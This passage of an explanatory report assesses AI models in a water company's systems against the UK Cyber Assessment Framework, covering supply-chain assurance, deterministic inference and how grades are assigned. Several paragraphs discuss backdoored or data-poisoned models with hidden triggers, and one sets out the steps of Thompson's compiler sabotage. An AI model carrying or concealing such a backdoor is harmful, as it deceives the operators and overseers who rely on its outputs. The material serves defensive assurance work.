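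A critic would say that such safeguards limit harm but do not supply the missing knowledge. If the research laboratory announced that someone had poisoned one of its datasets, a company without training records could not tell whether its own model was affected. Safeguards also work only where engineers can define a safe limit. They can do this for a reservoir, but it is much harder for an AI agent that edits files and settings across a network. Such safeguards can therefore justify a rating of "achieved" for some systems, mainly those in which the model does a narrow job, but not for all.

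### The comparison with closed-source software

Most commercial software comes without its source code, so operators already depend on programs they cannot read. Nobody suggests that a hospital must fail A4 because it runs Windows. If closed-source programs can pass, it seems unfair to count a model's opacity against it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that even source code may not reveal what a program does. The attack he described works through a compiler:

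1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could see this change.
2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new copy of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the original source code.

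The sabotaged compiler will turn clean compiler source code into another sabotaged compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

For the buyer, the problem with AI is much like the one with Thompson's compiler. The water company can't read the vendor's scheduling program or the laboratory's weights, and a valid signature wouldn't reveal sabotage in either. A clean training script may be no more reassuring than the clean source code of Thompson's compiler. A backdoor can also pass from a model to models derived from it, though less reliably than Thompson's passes from one compiler to the next.

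Opaque models differ from closed-source programs, however, in how well their suppliers can examine them. A company that sells a closed-source program has the source code and can pay someone to read it, even if its engineers no longer understand the older parts. A model's maker has the weights, the data and the training code, but still cannot look up the part that would respond to a trigger.

Diverse double-compiling, a check published in 2005 by the American security researcher David A. Wheeler, can detect Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, and then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it exactly. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which people can then read.

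Wheeler's check requires a process that gives the same output every time. Most large training runs do not, though that may change. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and a project called slime have made reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, fully repeatable. An auditor with enough computing power could then check a maker's training record by repeating the run exactly. But a match would show only that the maker had used the data and code it named. If the data contained poison nobody had noticed, both copies of the model would have the same backdoor.

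A4 does not require operators to be able to read the products they buy, and the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks it does. An assessor can treat a parts list from either kind of supplier in the same way, but should give less weight to a model maker's assurance that its product has no hidden functions, because nobody at the company can read the model to check.

### Automated decisions under B4.b

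Outcome B4.b, on secure configuration, has a green statement that applies more directly to AI: if an operator uses automated decision-making technologies, "their operation is well understood, and decisions can be replicated". The amber column has no such statement, so an operator can reach "partially achieved" without meeting it.

A strict reading of "well understood" would require someone to explain why the pump model forecast 2.4 million litres instead of 3 million. A looser reading would require staff to know what information the model uses, how accurate it is in different conditions, and what happens when it is wrong. The looser reading fits better, because the NCSC refers to the technology's operation and placed the statement in an outcome about configuring systems. ETSI's standard recommends, but does not require, that developers make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by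 making them explainable.

Even on the looser reading, a good average score is not enough. The company could also change one input at a time and check whether the forecast responds sensibly. If raising the temperature from 20°C to 30°C lowers the demand forecast, something is wrong, and staff do not yet understand the model well enough to rely on it in summer.

A decision can be replicated without being understood. A backdoored model, for example, will repeat its bad forecast whenever it gets the same input. Replication is still useful after an incident, because investigators can rerun the forecast, changing one reading each time, until the error disappears. This may lead them to the trigger.

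To make reruns possible, Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling each response with the exact versions of the model, its instructions, its settings and the documents it looked up. If the water company kept the assistant's weights but later edited the manuals it reads, the same question could get a different answer.

### Why language models give different answers

A forecasting model with fixed weights normally returns the same number for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, but a language model often gives different answers. This is partly because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, and most services then pick one at random, roughly in proportion to those probabilities. If the model gives "seal" 60%, "valve" 30% and "motor" 10% after "Replace the", an engineer who asks the same question three times may get advice about three different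 parts.

An operator can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the service always take the most probable token. The operator can also fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not prevent differences in the arithmetic itself.

Those differences come from rounding and the order of additions, as they do in training. They usually do not matter, but if "seal" and "valve" are almost tied, at 40.01% and 39.99%, a tiny change can reverse their order. The rest of the output can then change too, because each word depends on the ones before it.

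A language model service can answer the same request differently, usually because it processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Engineers commonly blamed graphics processors for carrying out additions in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that this is not the main cause. Repeating the same large multiplication on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time. *LLM-42* (2026) makes clear that other customers' words do not enter the calculation and affect only how the software groups the additions. A customer can't control how busy the service is, so the answer it gets may change with the time of day.

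Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant software to divide the sums the same way for any batch size. Given the same request 1,000 times, the standard software produced 80 different answers and the new version produced one. The new version was slower. In one test, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method became part of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

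*LLM-42* describes an approach with less overhead for services where only some requests need exact repetition. The service generates text at normal speed, checks it using a fixed order of operations, and goes back to correct any token that differs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact repetition.

An operator that runs an open-weight language model on its own machines can therefore now make its decisions replicable at a moderate cost. It should keep the same hardware as well as the same software, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) treats the type and number of graphics processors as sources of variation, alongside batch size. An operator that uses a hosted model would need a contract in which the provider promises both repeatable output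 and access to the old version.

### Grading the water company

The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on the Implementation of the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations* (2025) requires the 17 designated water companies in England and Wales to use the CAF. The Inspectorate expects each company to submit a self-assessment every year against two profiles, a sector profile and a more demanding enhanced profile.

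Suppose the water company assesses itself against version 4.0, and everything except the forecasting model clearly meets the green statements. The vendor follows an established development framework, signs its updates, monitors its libraries and has independent evidence that it can withstand capable attackers. The company has tested the product and installed the float switch.

In the first case, the research laboratory has published its training data, code and records. The vendor has shown the water company its tuning data and explained how the data company checked it. In the second case, the vendor has been just as open about its own work, but the laboratory published only the weights and a short model card, so the vendor knows which release it used but not what data the laboratory trained it on.

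| Outcome | Training data disclosed | Training data undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A4.a, suppliers | Achieved, because the company has a deep understanding of the supply chain and its risks | Partially achieved, because it knows who is in the chain but not where the laboratory's data came from |
| A4.b, software | Achieved, because the vendor can demonstrate a thorough understanding of composition and provenance | Partially achieved, because the vendor can demonstrate only a limited understanding |

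The A4.a grade for the undisclosed model is the most debatable of the four. Another assessor could grade it "achieved" on the grounds that A4.a is about companies, that the water company knows who runs and owns the laboratory, and that missing training data is a matter for A4.b.

Under either set of facts, a stricter assessor could count the laboratory as a critical supplier, since a fault in its weights could empty the reservoir, and this could lower the A4.a grade. The laboratory would then have to demonstrate security suited to defending against capable attackers, and publishing a dataset does not demonstrate this. If it could show only ordinary precautions, the grade would be "partially achieved". If it did not answer, the company would miss the amber statement too, and the grade would probably be "not achieved".

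Even with disclosure, the grade under A4.b can also depend on which computers the assessor counts. To reach "achieved", the company must believe that the environments used to produce the software are secure enough against capable attackers. An assessor who looks only at the vendor's own computers would give "achieved", but one who includes the laboratory's training computers would want a reason for that belief and might give "partially achieved" if the company had none.

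For the undisclosed model, "partially achieved" is the best grade on A4.b, though assessors could differ in both directions. One might apply the red statement because the vendor does not know how most of the model was made. That seems too harsh for a vendor that knows the maker, the exact release and all of its own tuning data, though it would be right if the vendor had downloaded the weights from an anonymous account. Another might accept the float switch and a written risk assessment as compensating measures and give "achieved", but the company still could not tell whether a newly discovered case of poisoned data affected its model.

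The vendor's willingness to show its records could matter more than the laboratory's. If the vendor understood its tuning data thoroughly but refused to show anyone its records, the water company would fit neither the red column nor the amber one. The NCSC leaves such a case to the assessor's judgement, but the Government Cyber Unit tells its reviewers that the grade should usually be "not achieved". Under that approach, the water company would get a worse grade with a secretive vendor than with an open one that admits it does not know what the laboratory did.

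If the profile sets the target for A4.b at "partially achieved", the water company can reach it with either model. If the target is "achieved", a company with the undisclosed model would have to get its vendor to rebuild the product on a disclosed one, or convince the assessor that its safeguards make up for what the vendor does not know.
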